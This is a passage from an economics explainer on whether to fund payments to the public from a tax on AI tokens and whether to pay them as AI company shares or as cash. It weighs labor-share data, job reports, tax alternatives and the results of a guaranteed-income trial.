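*The AI Layoff Trap* (Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026), the paper Santens draws on, gives a different reason to tax automation. In the earlier example of 20 companies, a company that replaces a worker saves $20,000 but reduces the group's total sales by $40,000. It loses only $2,000 of those sales, and the other 19 companies lose the remaining $38,000.

When a company automates, it saves *s*, and the resulting loss of spending, *L*, is spread equally across all *N* companies. Each company therefore automates if *s* is greater than *L/N*, but companies as a group gain only if *s* is greater than *L*. More competition makes this problem worse because each company bears a smaller share of the loss. A monopolist would bear the whole loss, so it would automate only if *s* were greater than *L*.

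Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that a UBI can't solve this problem. The payments give people more to spend whether or not a company automates, so the company still compares a saving of $20,000 with a loss of $2,000. Falk and Tsoukalas reach the same conclusion about giving workers shares. If workers owned half of the companies in the example and spent their dividends, $10,000 of each $20,000 saving would return to the companies as sales. But the displaced worker's spending would still fall by $30,000, and each company would still have a reason to automate.

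The proposed solution is a tax equal to the loss that a company imposes on the others by automating, *L*(1 − 1/*N*), or $38,000 in the example. Automating would then cost each company $40,000 in tax and lost sales, twice what the company would save.

The result is evidence only that shares and cash would not prevent layoffs. Both could still help people who had lost their jobs. In Bridgewater's plan, the tax, not the shares, would slow automation. But a tax on tokens is an imprecise way to do this, because it would also apply to AI that replaces no workers.

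The paper also shows a conflict between preventing layoffs and raising money. The $38,000 tax raises nothing, because no company automates. A $10,000 tax raises $200,000 from the 20 companies but saves no jobs. Real companies differ, so a real tax would save some jobs and raise some money, but the more jobs it saved, the less money it would raise for shares or cash.

### What economists would tax instead

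If AI reduces wages, governments will need new revenue whether or not they give people shares or cash. In *The future of tax policy* (2026), the economists Korinek and Lockwood argue that most of the tax burden will have to move away from labor. They want governments to distinguish between services that people consume and capital that businesses use to produce things, and to rely mainly on consumption taxes in the early stages of AI's growth.

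Taxing business tools distorts how companies produce things. If a bakery pays tax on the AI that plans its deliveries, it might buy another van instead, even though the AI would do the job with less fuel. A tax on bread raises money without affecting that decision. This is an argument against any token tax on businesses, unless the harm from layoffs is large enough to justify the distortion.

A broad consumption tax would also raise the money more reliably. Americans consume more than $20 trillion of goods and services a year, so a tax of about 3 percent on all of it would raise $600 billion even before AI sales grow. The rate would have to be higher if Congress exempted food and rent. Poorer families spend a larger share of their income, so the tax alone would hurt them most, but equal payments in cash or shares would more than compensate most of them.

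Taxes on profits would fall more directly on owners. The corporate income tax raised about $450 billion in fiscal year 2025, so Congress would have to more than double the 21 percent rate to get another $600 billion from today's profits. Wamhoff and colleagues describe ways to collect more besides raising the rate, such as taxing profits that companies shift to tax havens. They also discuss Senator Ron Wyden's bill, which would tax very wealthy people each year on the rising value of their publicly traded shares and so would reach founders who never sell.

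Many economists would prefer to tax rents, the profits left over after investors have earned an ordinary return. Letting companies write off investments immediately helps to do this if they can't also deduct interest. Suppose a company invests $100 and pays tax at 21 percent. The write-off saves it $21, so the government has in effect paid for 21 percent of the investment. If the investment returns $105 a year later, the government collects $22.05, which is its $21 plus an ordinary 5 percent return. If the investment returns $200, the government collects $42. The government earns more than an ordinary return only when the company does, so the tax doesn't discourage ordinary investment.

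Wamhoff and colleagues describe repealing the write-off as one way to reduce the tax advantage of machines, while supporters of taxing rents would keep it and end the deduction for interest. Their approach relies on AI companies earning exceptional profits. If competition from cheaper models eliminates those profits, customers will receive the gains, and a consumption tax would collect more of those gains than a rent tax.

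## What the same money buys as cash and as shares

Whichever tax raises the money, $1,000 of shares that people can sell immediately is worth the same as $1,000 of cash, minus the cost of selling. Someone who has to pay rent can sell the shares, and someone who gets cash but wants to own part of Nvidia can buy shares. If everyone sold on the first day, the government would have bought hundreds of billions of dollars of shares that went straight back on the market, when it could have sent people the cash instead.

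Shares that people aren't allowed to sell can be worth less to them than the same amount of cash. Someone who owes $2,220 on a credit card at 21 percent interest could clear the debt with cash and save $466 a year. The same amount in locked shares with a 5 percent return would earn them $111 a year. They could try to borrow against the shares, but the government might forbid that too.

Shares also pay out later than a cash benefit, and nobody knows how much they will pay. They may carry votes, though a small shareholder's votes have little influence, and they may have stronger legal protection than a benefit.

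### How long shares take to match the cash

An example shows how much the delay matters. If a token tax raised $600 billion a year in today's dollars, the optimistic reading of Bridgewater's estimate, that would be about $2,220 a year for each of 270 million adults.

Paid out as cash, the tax would give everyone $185 a month. A UBI of $1,000 a month would cost $3.24 trillion a year, so the tax would cover about 18 percent of it. Dynan and colleagues calculate that a larger payment of $15,000 a year for every person would cost more than $5 trillion, nearly as much as all federal spending apart from defense and interest.

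Suppose the government puts each person's $2,220 into shares every year. Nobody sells, all returns go into more shares, and there are no fees or taxes. If people later withdraw 4 percent of their balance each year, the withdrawal matches the $2,220 a year they gave up in cash once the balance reaches $55,500, or 25 times the yearly contribution.

If shares return *r* a year after inflation, the balance after *n* years is ((1 + *r*)ⁿ − 1)/*r* times the yearly contribution. It reaches 25 times the contribution when (1 + *r*)ⁿ = 1 + 25*r*. That takes about 17 years at a 5 percent return and 13 years at 10 percent. US stocks have historically returned roughly 7 percent, and at that rate it would take about 15 years.

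| Years of contributions | Balance at 5% | Yearly draw | Balance at 10% | Yearly draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $7,000 | $280 | $7,300 | $290 |
| 5 | $12,300 | $490 | $13,600 | $540 |
| 10 | $27,900 | $1,120 | $35,400 | $1,420 |
| 13 | $39,300 | $1,570 | $54,400 | $2,180 |
| 17 | $57,400 | $2,290 | $90,000 | $3,600 |
| 30 | $147,500 | $5,900 | $365,200 | $14,610 |

The tax would never cover a UBI of $1,000 a month if it were paid out as cash, but the draw from shares would reach that level after 42 years at 5 percent or 28 years at 10 percent.

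After 17 years, a cash recipient would have received about $37,700 and a share recipient nothing. If the government then stopped buying shares and paid the tax revenue to everyone in cash, the share recipient would get about $4,500 a year, twice as much as the cash recipient. They would need around 16 more years to make up for the payments they missed. Someone who was 30 when the program began would be about 63 by then, though they would also still own the shares.

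A crash could delay this further. If prices halved just before the payments started in year 17, the balance would drop from $57,400 to $28,700 and the yearly draw from $2,290 to $1,150. The cash recipient would still get $2,220 that year. To draw that much even after such a crash, shareholders would have to save for 26 years instead of 17. They could move some of the money into bonds beforehand, but that would lower their return.

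### If AI displaces workers sooner

Bridgewater's own forecast leaves little time for shares to grow. The firm thinks AI could displace 18 percent of jobs, possibly within five years, according to Forward Future's *AI taxes, chatbot loops, the AI energy shock* (2026). After five years, each person in the example would have $12,300 in shares and could draw about $41 a month.

According to the British magazine Prospect, US workers earned almost $12 trillion in 2024, which is about $75,000 each. The draw would replace less than 1 percent of an average wage, and $2,220 a year in cash would replace about 3 percent. If AI displaced 18 percent of jobs at average pay, workers would lose roughly $2.2 trillion in wages. Giving the whole tax to displaced workers would replace about 28 percent of that.

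Shares would help more if people could sell them after losing a job. The $12,300 would then replace about two months of average pay, while everyone else's shares could keep growing. Dynan and colleagues describe accounts that people could cash in after specified life events, and Anthropic has proposed similar accounts. The government would only have to check that someone had lost a job, not whether AI was the reason.

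Alternatively, the government could borrow money to buy the shares early. To give every adult $55,500 of shares immediately, it would have to borrow $15 trillion, which would increase the federal debt by nearly half. Interest at 4 percent would cost $600 billion a year, all the revenue from the token tax. People could then draw $2,220 a year from their shares, the same amount the tax could have paid them in cash without any borrowing.

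If prices then halved, the government would owe $15 trillion for shares worth $7.5 trillion. Dynan and colleagues warn that official projections could make the budget look healthier than it is by counting the expected returns but ignoring the risk. They are more sympathetic to small purchases, which would limit the losses and give the government a program it could expand later.

### What early buyers gain

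The best reply to these objections is that early shareholders benefit from growth that later cash payments can't recover. In *Universal Basic Capital*, Berggruen and Gardels want everyone to own a stake in AI because wages may become a less effective way to share prosperity. If AI companies became ten times as valuable, $2,220 of shares would be worth $22,200, while someone who had received cash and spent it on groceries would have none of that gain.

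The government could try to tax the gain later and pay it out as cash. However, Dynan and colleagues point out that companies have many ways to reduce their taxable profits, such as by moving them abroad. This tax avoidance would leave more money for shareholders and less for a cash program funded by taxes on profits.

The return on shares depends on the purchase price as well as on how early they are bought. Anthropic sold shares for $83 each before it began trading on 19 November. They opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Someone who bought $2,220 of shares at the offer price had about $2,600 by the end of the day, while someone who spent the same amount at the opening price had about $1,930. A commentator quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) partly attributed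 the swings to "wildly different opinions" about the company's future profits.

According to Bridgewater, Jensen and two colleagues argued in January that markets had not priced in many of the indirect effects of AI investment. If those effects include higher profits for AI companies, the government should buy shares soon. But the share price will already include those profits if investors expect them.

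Waiting for proof would be expensive, though. Dynan and colleagues suggest that Congress could pass a law under which the government would start buying shares once capital's share of national income rose above a set level. By then, investors would probably have noticed the same trend and pushed up share prices. Cash payments don't have this problem, because the government can start them in the month people need them. The likely rise in share prices is the strongest reason to begin a share program before anyone knows how much damage AI will do.

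### How government purchases affect prices

The government would spend $600 billion a year on shares in a few companies. That is almost three times the combined total of about $208 billion raised in the four largest initial public offerings (IPOs, in which companies first sell shares to the public).

The table compares one year of purchases with the value of five companies that might qualify. Four of the values come from ABC News. OpenAI's is the $1.25 trillion valuation it is seeking from private investors, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

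| Company | Value | $600 billion as a share of its value |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $3.8 trillion | 16% |
| Nvidia | $3.6 trillion | 17% |
| SpaceX | $1.95 trillion | 31% |
| Anthropic | $1.75 trillion | 34% |
| OpenAI | $1.25 trillion | 48% |
| All five | $12.35 trillion | 5% |

If the five companies grew by 5 percent a year and paid no dividends, citizens would own about 55 percent of them after 17 years, slightly more than Sanders's stock levy would take. Many owners wouldn't want to sell that much. Founders want to keep control, and index funds have to hold the companies in their index. The government would have to offer higher prices until enough owners agreed to sell.

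Nobody can be sure how much the purchases would raise share prices, but even a 10 percent rise across all five companies would give existing owners a paper gain of about $1.2 trillion, twice what the government spent that year. Each citizen's $2,220 would then buy shares that would otherwise have cost about $2,020. If prices fell back after the purchases ended, the citizen would lose the difference.

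Much of the increase in share prices could come before the government bought anything, because investors would start buying as soon as they expected Congress to pass the plan. People who already owned the shares would benefit most, and the government would pay the higher price from its first purchase.

These gains strengthen critics' complaint about public support for the industry. Bearer-Friend and Polcz designed their stock levy to give the public a stake without "shifting more public funds into private hands".

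The token tax would lower share prices by reducing AI companies' sales and profits. If, for example, the tax reduced a company's value from $1 trillion to $850 billion and the share purchases then raised it by 10 percent to $935 billion, the owners would be $65 billion worse off than without the plan. They would be $150 billion worse off if the government paid out the same tax as cash.

The plan as a whole might therefore hurt the industry. But AI companies' owners would still do better if the government spent the revenue on shares in those companies than if it gave people cash. Recipients would use some of the cash to buy AI shares, but most of it for other things.

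### Private companies, losses and dividends

Shares in some of the leading AI companies could be hard to buy. OpenAI, for example, is still private and has postponed its IPO to the first half of 2027. In September, it wanted to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. EconoTimes reports that it has since lowered its target to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion because too few investors were interested.

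An adviser to wealthy investors told the Financial Times that none of their clients wanted to take part, according to JRJ's Chinese-language *Trillion-Dollar Valuation Questioned* (2026). OpenAI has raised about $11 billion so far, and its operating losses are nearly 24 times Anthropic's, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026).

A token tax that raised $600 billion a year would bring in the missing $9 billion in less than a week. The government could easily complete the fundraising round, but it would be buying shares that professional investors had examined and turned down. Those investors could be wrong, but if they were right, every citizen would own part of an overpriced company.

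Private shares also have no daily market price, so officials would have to negotiate a price with the company or its investors. Citizens might be unable to sell the shares even if the law allowed it, because they would have to wait for an IPO or find a private buyer, and many private companies restrict such sales.

The government could avoid these problems by buying only listed shares, but it would miss any growth before companies go public. SpaceX and Anthropic were each worth more than $1 trillion when they began trading. Dynan and colleagues cite an estimate that private firms hold 19 percent of US corporate capital, up from 8 percent in 2000. They warn that investing in private firms would be complicated and could lead to prominent losses.

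Shares in even a successful company may not provide an income. Young AI companies usually need their cash for chips and data centers, so few pay dividends. Someone who owned shares that paid no dividends and could never sell them would receive no money, however valuable the shares became.

In the worked example, people could get their 4 percent by selling one in every 25 shares each year, so the program would have to let them sell a little at a time. As with Sanders' fund, growth in the value of the remaining shares could more than make up for those sold.

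Large US companies together pay yearly dividends of a little over 1 percent of their value. A $55,500 balance in an index fund would provide around $600 a year without selling any shares, still far less than the $2,220 in cash. Many companies return money by buying back their own shares instead. That can raise the share price, but people who can't sell get no cash from it.

### AI shares or the whole stock market

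Companies would lobby hard for a place on Congress's list of "leading" AI companies, because the purchases could raise their share prices. If the price of a $1 trillion company rose by 10 percent, its owners would gain $100 billion. Officials would also have to decide when to remove a struggling company, knowing that removing it would probably lower its share price.

A broad index would avoid most of these decisions. The government could buy shares in every listed US company in proportion to its market value, so investors would determine how much of the fund each company made up. The choice of index would still matter. An S&P 500 fund wouldn't yet include SpaceX or Anthropic. A fund covering the whole market could include both, but not OpenAI.

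Buying a broad index would also affect prices less. US households own about $57 trillion of stock and mutual funds, so $600 billion is about 1 percent of their holdings, compared with 5 percent of the value of the five AI companies. The purchases would still benefit existing shareholders, but much less of the money would go to the AI industry.

The main reason to choose an index is still that the profits from AI may go to other businesses. Windfall Trust's *Brief #12* includes AI companies' suppliers among the possible winners. It also warns that the benefits might go to consumers instead, in which case even a broad index might not gain much.

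The table gives an invented example in which AI companies make up a fifth of the market. If they keep most of the gains from AI, their shares triple and other shares rise by 20 percent. If the businesses that use AI benefit most, AI shares halve and other shares rise by 80 percent. If competition passes the gains on to consumers, AI shares halve and other shares don't change.

| Who gains most from AI | $2,220 in AI shares becomes | $2,220 in a broad index becomes |
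|---|---|---|
| AI companies | $6,660 | $3,460 |
| Businesses that use AI | $1,110 | $3,420 |
| Consumers, through lower prices | $1,110 | $2,000 |

If all three outcomes are equally likely, both investments are worth $2,960 on average. But the AI shares lose half their value in two of the three cases, while the index never loses more than about 10 percent. For a family with no other savings, the index is the better choice. AI shares would be worth the extra risk only if they did especially well in the years when wages fell.

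## Does AI move income from workers to owners, and to which owners?

Shares protect workers from AI only if AI moves income from wages to profits and those profits go to the companies whose shares the workers hold. Cash payments depend less on who gains from AI, because the government can tax profits, land or spending. But the government can only pay out what it collects, so it also needs to know where the income went.

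### How far the labor share has fallen

The labor share of US businesses outside farming was 53.0 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). That is the lowest level since the series began in 1947. These businesses produce about three quarters of GDP.

Workers' share of what businesses produce stayed around 63 percent through the late 20th century, according to the New York Fed's *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026). It was 63.9 percent in early 2000, according to Popular Information's *A new low for American workers*. If it were still 63.9 percent, workers would earn roughly $2.5 trillion more a year, or about $16,000 each.

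Most of the decline in the labor share came before modern AI. In June, the New York Fed economists calculated that the share had fallen 1.6 percentage points since before the pandemic, and it has dropped by less than a point since June. So roughly three quarters of the fall since 2000 happened before 2020, and OpenAI didn't release ChatGPT until November 2022.

The decline in labor's share of income has recently sped up, though. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, called it particularly steep over the past year, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). Meanwhile, the September edition of the government's *Productivity and Costs* reported that corporations outside finance earned 17.8 percent more profit per unit of output than a year earlier.

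AI is only one of many possible causes of the decline in workers' share of income. Barr listed three: technology that reduces the demand for workers, industries with fewer competitors, and weaker bargaining power. Grossman and Oberfield (2021), in *The Elusive Explanation for the Declining Labor Share*, add globalization and changes in the workforce. They conclude that economists have explained the decline "many times over". If five studies each attribute half of the decline to a different cause, they explain 250 percent of it, so some of them must be wrong or counting the same effect twice. A study that attributed the latest drop to AI would have the same problem.

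The New York Fed economists found that the drop in the labor share after the pandemic, like earlier drops, came from lower labor shares within industries, not from growth in industries that employ few people. This doesn't show whether AI contributed, because AI could also reduce the labor share within an industry, and their breakdown by industry ends in 2024.

### Disputes over the measurement

Economists disagree about how much of the decline in labor's share of income is real. Joel Prakken, a former chief US economist at S&P Global, argues in Haver Analytics' *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (2026) that tariffs distort the official figure. Suppose a company sells goods for $100, of which $55 goes to workers, $38 to owners and $7 to the government in taxes on production and imports. If a new tariff adds $2 to the price, the official labor share falls from 55 to 53.9 percent, although workers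 and owners receive the same amounts as before. If these taxes are excluded from the calculation, the labor share is 59.1 percent both before and after the tariff.

After removing these taxes, Prakken finds no decline since ChatGPT appeared. But his data end in the first quarter of 2026, just before the official share fell by almost another point.

Business owners also distort the measured labor share when they take pay for their work as profit. A consultant whose own company pays her a salary of $400,000 might reorganize it to lower her taxes, then take $150,000 as salary and $250,000 as profit. She does the same work for the same money, but the statistics now count $250,000 of it as capital income. Smith, Yagan and colleagues (2021), in *The Rise of Pass-Throughs and the Decline of the Labor Share*, attribute a third of the decline in the corporate labor share between 1978 and 2017 to such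 changes.

| Measure | Earlier labor share | Later labor share |
|---|---|---|
| Official series for businesses outside farming | 63.9% in early 2000 | 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026 |
| Prakken's series without taxes on production and imports | 69% in 2000 | 61% in 2022, with no decline by early 2026 |
| Corporations only, from the Becker Friedman Institute's summary of Smith and colleagues | 62.9% around 1980 | 57.9%, or about 59.5% after correcting for reorganized businesses |

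All three measures fell by several points, so the long decline is real. Its size is uncertain, and most uncertain for the period that coincides with modern AI.

The labor share can also fall without a company's owners gaining. Suppose a company produces $100 of goods, pays $55 in wages and spends $10 replacing worn-out equipment, which leaves $35 for its owners. It then adopts AI, and now pays $52 in wages and $15 to replace chips that wear out quickly. The labor share has fallen by three points, but the owners are left with only $33, and the chipmaker has gained instead.

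A fall in labor's share of income does not mean that pay has fallen. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, calls the alarm over the labor share "vastly misleading" in *The False Panic Over Workers' Declining Share of Income*. The economist Jared Bernstein is much more worried, but a formula in his *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?* shows how both can be right. The labor share changes by roughly the growth of hourly pay after inflation, minus the growth of productivity, so it can fall while pay rises if productivity rises faster.

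Over the year to the third quarter of 2026, hourly pay grew 1.0 percent after inflation and productivity grew 2.1 percent. The formula implies that the labor share fell by about 1.1 percent, or 0.6 percentage points. The average worker was slightly better off but received only about half of the productivity gain. Bernstein warns that high earners can raise the average while people in the middle fall behind.

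### What the job figures show

US unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, while employers cut a net 6,000 jobs, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). That rate rules out mass unemployment for now, but it doesn't measure how many people AI has displaced, because displaced workers may have taken worse jobs or stopped looking. Dynan and colleagues cite a study of telephone operators who lost their work to mechanical switches. A decade later, the operators tended to have lower-paying occupations or no job.

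Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month, or 0.3 percent of all layoffs and dismissals. If Bar Dea's 18 percent displacement took ten years, more jobs would be lost in an average month than Goldman counted in the whole period.

Companies' explanations for job cuts are unreliable. An executive who cuts staff because sales are weak may prefer to cite AI, while another may avoid mentioning it for fear of bad publicity. The count also omits jobs that companies never fill. AI creates work as well. Goldman estimates that construction jobs tied to data centers are 319,000 above their trend, though many of those jobs will end when the buildings are finished.

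A November report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US finds that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict, according to Axios' *1m+ missing jobs* (2026). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The report attributes the 1.5 million shortfall to hires that companies never made, and names AI as a possible cause.

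The pattern fits AI, which does office work better than manual work such as plumbing. But it also fits higher interest rates and a correction after the hiring boom of 2021 and 2022, both of which began before companies had AI agents that could do much office work. The gap of 1.5 million also depends on the assumed trend. If there were initially 50 million white-collar jobs, lowering the assumed growth rate by 0.4 percentage points a year would remove nearly the whole gap after seven years. The fall of 700,000 doesn't depend on a trend, so it is stronger evidence that something has changed.

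Bridgewater's near-term analysis is much less alarming than its policy campaign. In *Assessing AI's Near-Term Effects on the Labor Market*, an excerpt from client research with charts from June 2026, Jensen calls the risk of a rise in displacement this year "modest". In a Census Bureau survey, fewer than 20 percent of US firms had used AI in the previous two weeks. Of the firms that had, more than 90 percent reported no effect on employment over six months, and more of the rest had added workers than had cut them. So fewer than 2 percent of all firms reported that AI had changed their employment in either direction.

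Jensen also thinks a shortage of computing capacity is slowing adoption, and that most Americans work in industries whose revenue AI doesn't seriously threaten. None of this contradicts Bar Dea's forecast, which concerns later years. If the shortage is holding displacement back, job losses could accelerate when it ends. Bridgewater's plan is therefore insurance against losses the firm expects but hasn't yet measured.

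AI could also reduce wages without replacing anyone. Krugman (2026), in *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy*, argues that spending on data centers is crowding out housing and factories, which employ far more people for the same investment. He expects slower wage growth, and possibly falling wages, but probably not mass unemployment. If he is right, layoff counts won't measure the harm to workers.

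### When automation lowers wages

In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), Acemoglu and Restrepo explain how automation can raise or lower wages. They treat production as a set of tasks, each done by a person or a machine.

Suppose production requires 100 tasks and businesses spend the same amount on each. Workers do 60 and machines do 40, so the labor share is 60 percent. If AI takes over six of the workers' tasks, the labor share falls to 54 percent. Those six tasks are a tenth of the workers' work, about as much as Acemoglu expects AI to be able to do within a decade.

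Wages may still rise, because AI makes production cheaper and the economy larger. Since wages fall from 60 to 54 percent of output, total wages rise only if output grows by more than 11 percent. In the simplest version of the model, output grows by a factor of about (worker's cost ÷ AI's cost)^0.06, where 0.06 is the share of all tasks that AI takes over.

| AI's cost for a task | Change in output | Labor share | Change in average wage |
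|---|---|---|---|
| Half of a worker's | +4% | 54% | −6% |
| A fifth of a worker's | +10% | 54% | −1% |
| A tenth of a worker's | +15% | 54% | +3% |

The labor share falls by the same amount in every row, but wages fall only if AI is not much cheaper than the people it replaces. Acemoglu and Restrepo call technologies that replace workers but save little money "so-so technologies". For example, an automated phone menu that saves a company a little money and annoys its customers eliminates jobs without making anything much cheaper. AI that lowers costs a lot could therefore be better for the average wage than AI that lowers them only a little.

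The table assumes that the number of machines stays the same. If businesses could buy as many chips and data centers as they wanted at a constant price, competition for workers would eventually raise the average wage whenever AI saved money. People with obsolete skills could still lose. If chips, electricity or land remain scarce, wages are more likely to stay down, and the owners of whatever is scarce would collect much of the gain.

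New tasks can also restore the labor share. If people take on six new tasks that AI can't do, and six of the machines' old tasks become obsolete, workers are back to 60 out of 100. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that automation and new tasks roughly canceled out in the United States between 1947 and 1987. From 1987 to 2017, automation reduced the demand for labor by about 0.7 percent a year, while new tasks increased it by only about half as much. Future wages therefore depend on how quickly people take on new tasks as well as on how much AI can do.

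### Four scenarios for the economy and the budget

Dynan and colleagues connect these possibilities to the federal budget. Their scenarios differ in how fast AI raises productivity, how many people lose work and who gets the extra income.

| Scenario | Extra GDP after 30 years | Lasting fall in the number of workers | Who gets the extra income | Effect on federal debt after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
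| Everyone gains | 16% | None | Everyone, in proportion to current income | Lower by 39% of GDP |
| Inequality rises | 16% | None | Workers and owners in the richest fifth | Lower by 49% of GDP |
| Jobs disappear and new ones emerge | 16% | 2% | Workers and owners in the richest fifth | Lower by about 49% of GDP |
| Capital wins | 35% | 6% | Owners in the richest fifth | Lower by 49% of GDP |

Official projections show federal debt growing from 101 percent of GDP in 2026 to 175 percent in three decades. A reduction of 49 percentage points would still leave it at 126 percent. AI would improve the budget in every scenario, but not by enough to pay for a new program of shares or cash.

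The economy gains about twice as much in the last scenario as in the second, but the debt falls by the same amount because the United States taxes capital lightly. Dynan and colleagues assume a tax rate of about 10 percent on new investments that earn an ordinary return, and 28 percent on existing assets and exceptional profits. They expect capital income to be split evenly between the two, which gives an average of 19 percent, and lower that to 15 percent to allow for tax evasion. By comparison, the richest fifth of households pay an average of 25.9 percent on all their income.

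In the last scenario, taxing the extra income at 25.9 percent would reduce the debt by 94 percent of GDP instead of 49 percent. In the thirtieth year, the higher rate would bring in about 2.8 percent of GDP more, or nearly $900 billion in an economy of today's size. That is more than the most optimistic reading of Bridgewater's estimate for the token tax. The public could receive the same amount by owning about an eighth of the capital that earns the extra income, not counting the cost of buying it.

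The calculation leaves out any loss of investment. Dynan and colleagues warn that higher taxes on capital would reduce saving and growth, and that owners could move their money abroad unless other countries also raised taxes. Still, a government that left its tax system unchanged would collect the least from each dollar of growth in the scenario where people most needed its help.

Although the labor share falls in the same scenario, people who keep their jobs earn what they would have earned without AI, and almost all the losses fall on those who don't. Dynan and colleagues, and Barr (2026) in *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards*, also acknowledge that AI could help people outside the richest fifth the most, which would reduce inequality. Workers could then share in the gains without either kind of program.

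### Whether shares insure workers

Andrew Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, argues in *Hedging the AI Singularity* (2025) that AI stocks could insure investors against a sudden leap in AI that leaves most of them worse off. Because the stocks could pay well in that event, investors may accept a lower average return on them, much as homeowners accept that fire insurance will probably cost them more than it pays.

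Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that AI destroys many jobs and an AI share becomes worth $300. Otherwise, the share is worth $80. Its average value is $102, but an investor worried about job losses might pay $110. A government that bought it for citizens would also pay $110 and lose about 7 percent on average.

The purchase could still be worthwhile. Stock prices mainly reflect the fears of people who own stocks, most of whom are fairly wealthy. Someone who has only a wage would suffer more from losing it and should value the insurance that AI shares provide more, but may have no savings to buy them with. This is a better argument for giving people AI shares than the hope that the shares are underpriced, because it holds even if investors have priced them correctly.

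Bridgewater's plan fails if AI companies don't keep the gains from AI. Competition from open-weight models could push the price of AI down toward the cost of running it. Chipmakers would gain if computing capacity stayed scarce, which Jensen expects to continue "well into next year and beyond". Landlords would gain if people saved money on other things and used it to compete for homes in the same cities.

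Suppose a worker earns $60,000 and has either $20,000 of AI shares, from which they draw 4 percent a year, or a yearly payment of $800 funded by a broad tax on consumption. AI then reduces their wage by 10 percent and raises total consumption by 10 percent.

If AI companies keep their profits high, their shares triple and shop prices don't change. If competition removes the profits, the shares lose three quarters of their value, but shop prices fall by 5 percent. The table shows what the worker's income would buy at today's prices.

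| | Before | High AI profits | Profits competed away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage | $60,000 | $54,000 | $56,840 |
| Draw from AI shares | $800 | $2,400 | $210 |
| **Total with shares** | $60,800 | $56,400 | $57,050 |
| Payment from consumption tax | $800 | $880 | $880 |
| **Total with cash** | $60,800 | $54,880 | $57,720 |

The shares work as insurance here because they leave the worker with nearly the same income in both outcomes, while the cash recipient's income differs by $2,840. The worker with shares loses money when profits disappear, but cheaper goods make up for the loss.

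That depends on the worker keeping the savings from cheaper goods. If higher rents canceled out those savings, the wage would buy only $54,000 of goods and the shares would add $200. The shareholder would have taken a pay cut and an investment loss with nothing to offset either, and would be $680 behind the cash recipient. Shares in a broad index would reduce this risk but not remove it, because private landlords own much of the country's housing.

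Cash payments are safer than AI shares only if the government funds them from something broader than AI. A payment funded by a tax on AI companies' profits would triple or shrink by three quarters, just as the shares do. One funded by a tax set as a percentage of the price of AI tokens would shrink if competition reduced spending on AI. With cash, Congress could also change the tax once it knew who had gained, for example by taxing land if landlords did best, whereas with shares the government has to choose the winners in advance.

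Neither the shares nor the cash does much for someone who loses their entire $60,000 salary. If they could sell their shares, they would get $60,000, a year's pay, when AI profits were high, but only $5,000, a month's pay, once competition had eliminated those profits. With the cash version, they would get $880 a year.

The shares could also fail as insurance if job losses come during a downturn. Jensen notes that companies have often waited for a downturn to replace workers with new technology. Share prices usually fall in downturns too, so many people could lose their jobs just when their shares were worth least.

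## What people do with cash and with shares

The comparisons so far assume that people keep working when they receive cash and hold their shares for years. Researchers have tested the first assumption by giving people money and tracking what they did next. The evidence on the second comes mainly from Russia and Czechoslovakia, whose governments offered citizens a claim on much of their countries' industry in the early 1990s.

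### $1,000 a month in Texas and Illinois

OpenResearch, a nonprofit that Sam Altman helped to fund, recruited 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 in northern Texas and northern Illinois. Their average household income was about $29,900 a year. From November 2020 to October 2023, OpenResearch gave 1,000 of them, chosen at random, $1,000 a month without conditions, and gave the other 2,000 $50 a month. Most participants had responded to a letter that promised only "$50 or more", so few probably joined hoping for a large payment.

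*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) measured how the money affected work. The table uses the paper's revised figures from January 2026.

| Outcome | Difference between the $1,000 group and the $50 group |
|---|---|
| Own income, excluding the payments | $1,800 a year lower |
| Household income, excluding the payments | About $3,200 a year lower |
| Share of people with a job | 4.1 percentage points lower |
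| Own working time | 1 to 2 hours a week lower |
| Average spell without a job | 0.8 months longer (7.8 months in the $50 group) |
| Hourly wage | No clear change |
| Starting a business | No clear change |

The recipients got $11,400 a year more than the comparison group, but their households earned $3,200 less, leaving them about $8,200 ahead. The fall in earnings was moderate, at 5 or 6 percent of what recipients would otherwise have made. Their partners cut their hours by about as much as the recipients did, which a study of individuals alone would have missed.

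The results fit less well with the claim that a basic income helps people move into better work. Recipients used most of their extra time for leisure. They searched longer between jobs, but the jobs they found were no better, and the data rule out an average raise of more than 58 cents an hour. Zuckerberg hoped a UBI would give people a cushion to try new ideas. Recipients did become more interested in starting a business and more willing to take financial risks, but they were hardly more likely to start one. Younger recipients may have studied a little more, though the difference could be due to chance.

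Life satisfaction rose in the first year and then returned to the level of the comparison group, so a one-year trial would have made the gain look lasting.

### Where the money went

*The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Consumption and Household Balance Sheets* (Bartik, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) followed the same people's spending and savings. Recipients reported spending at least $310 a month more, mainly on food, rent and transportation. Gifts and loans to relatives and charities rose by a quarter, from a low base. Reported spending and lower earnings account for about half of the money, and the researchers think most of the rest was spending that people forgot to report.

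Over three years, each recipient received $34,200 more than someone in the comparison group. Recipients saved a little more, but they also borrowed more, partly for cars, and their net worth ended up about $1,000 lower than the comparison group's. That estimate is imprecise, but it rules out a gain of more than $5,700.

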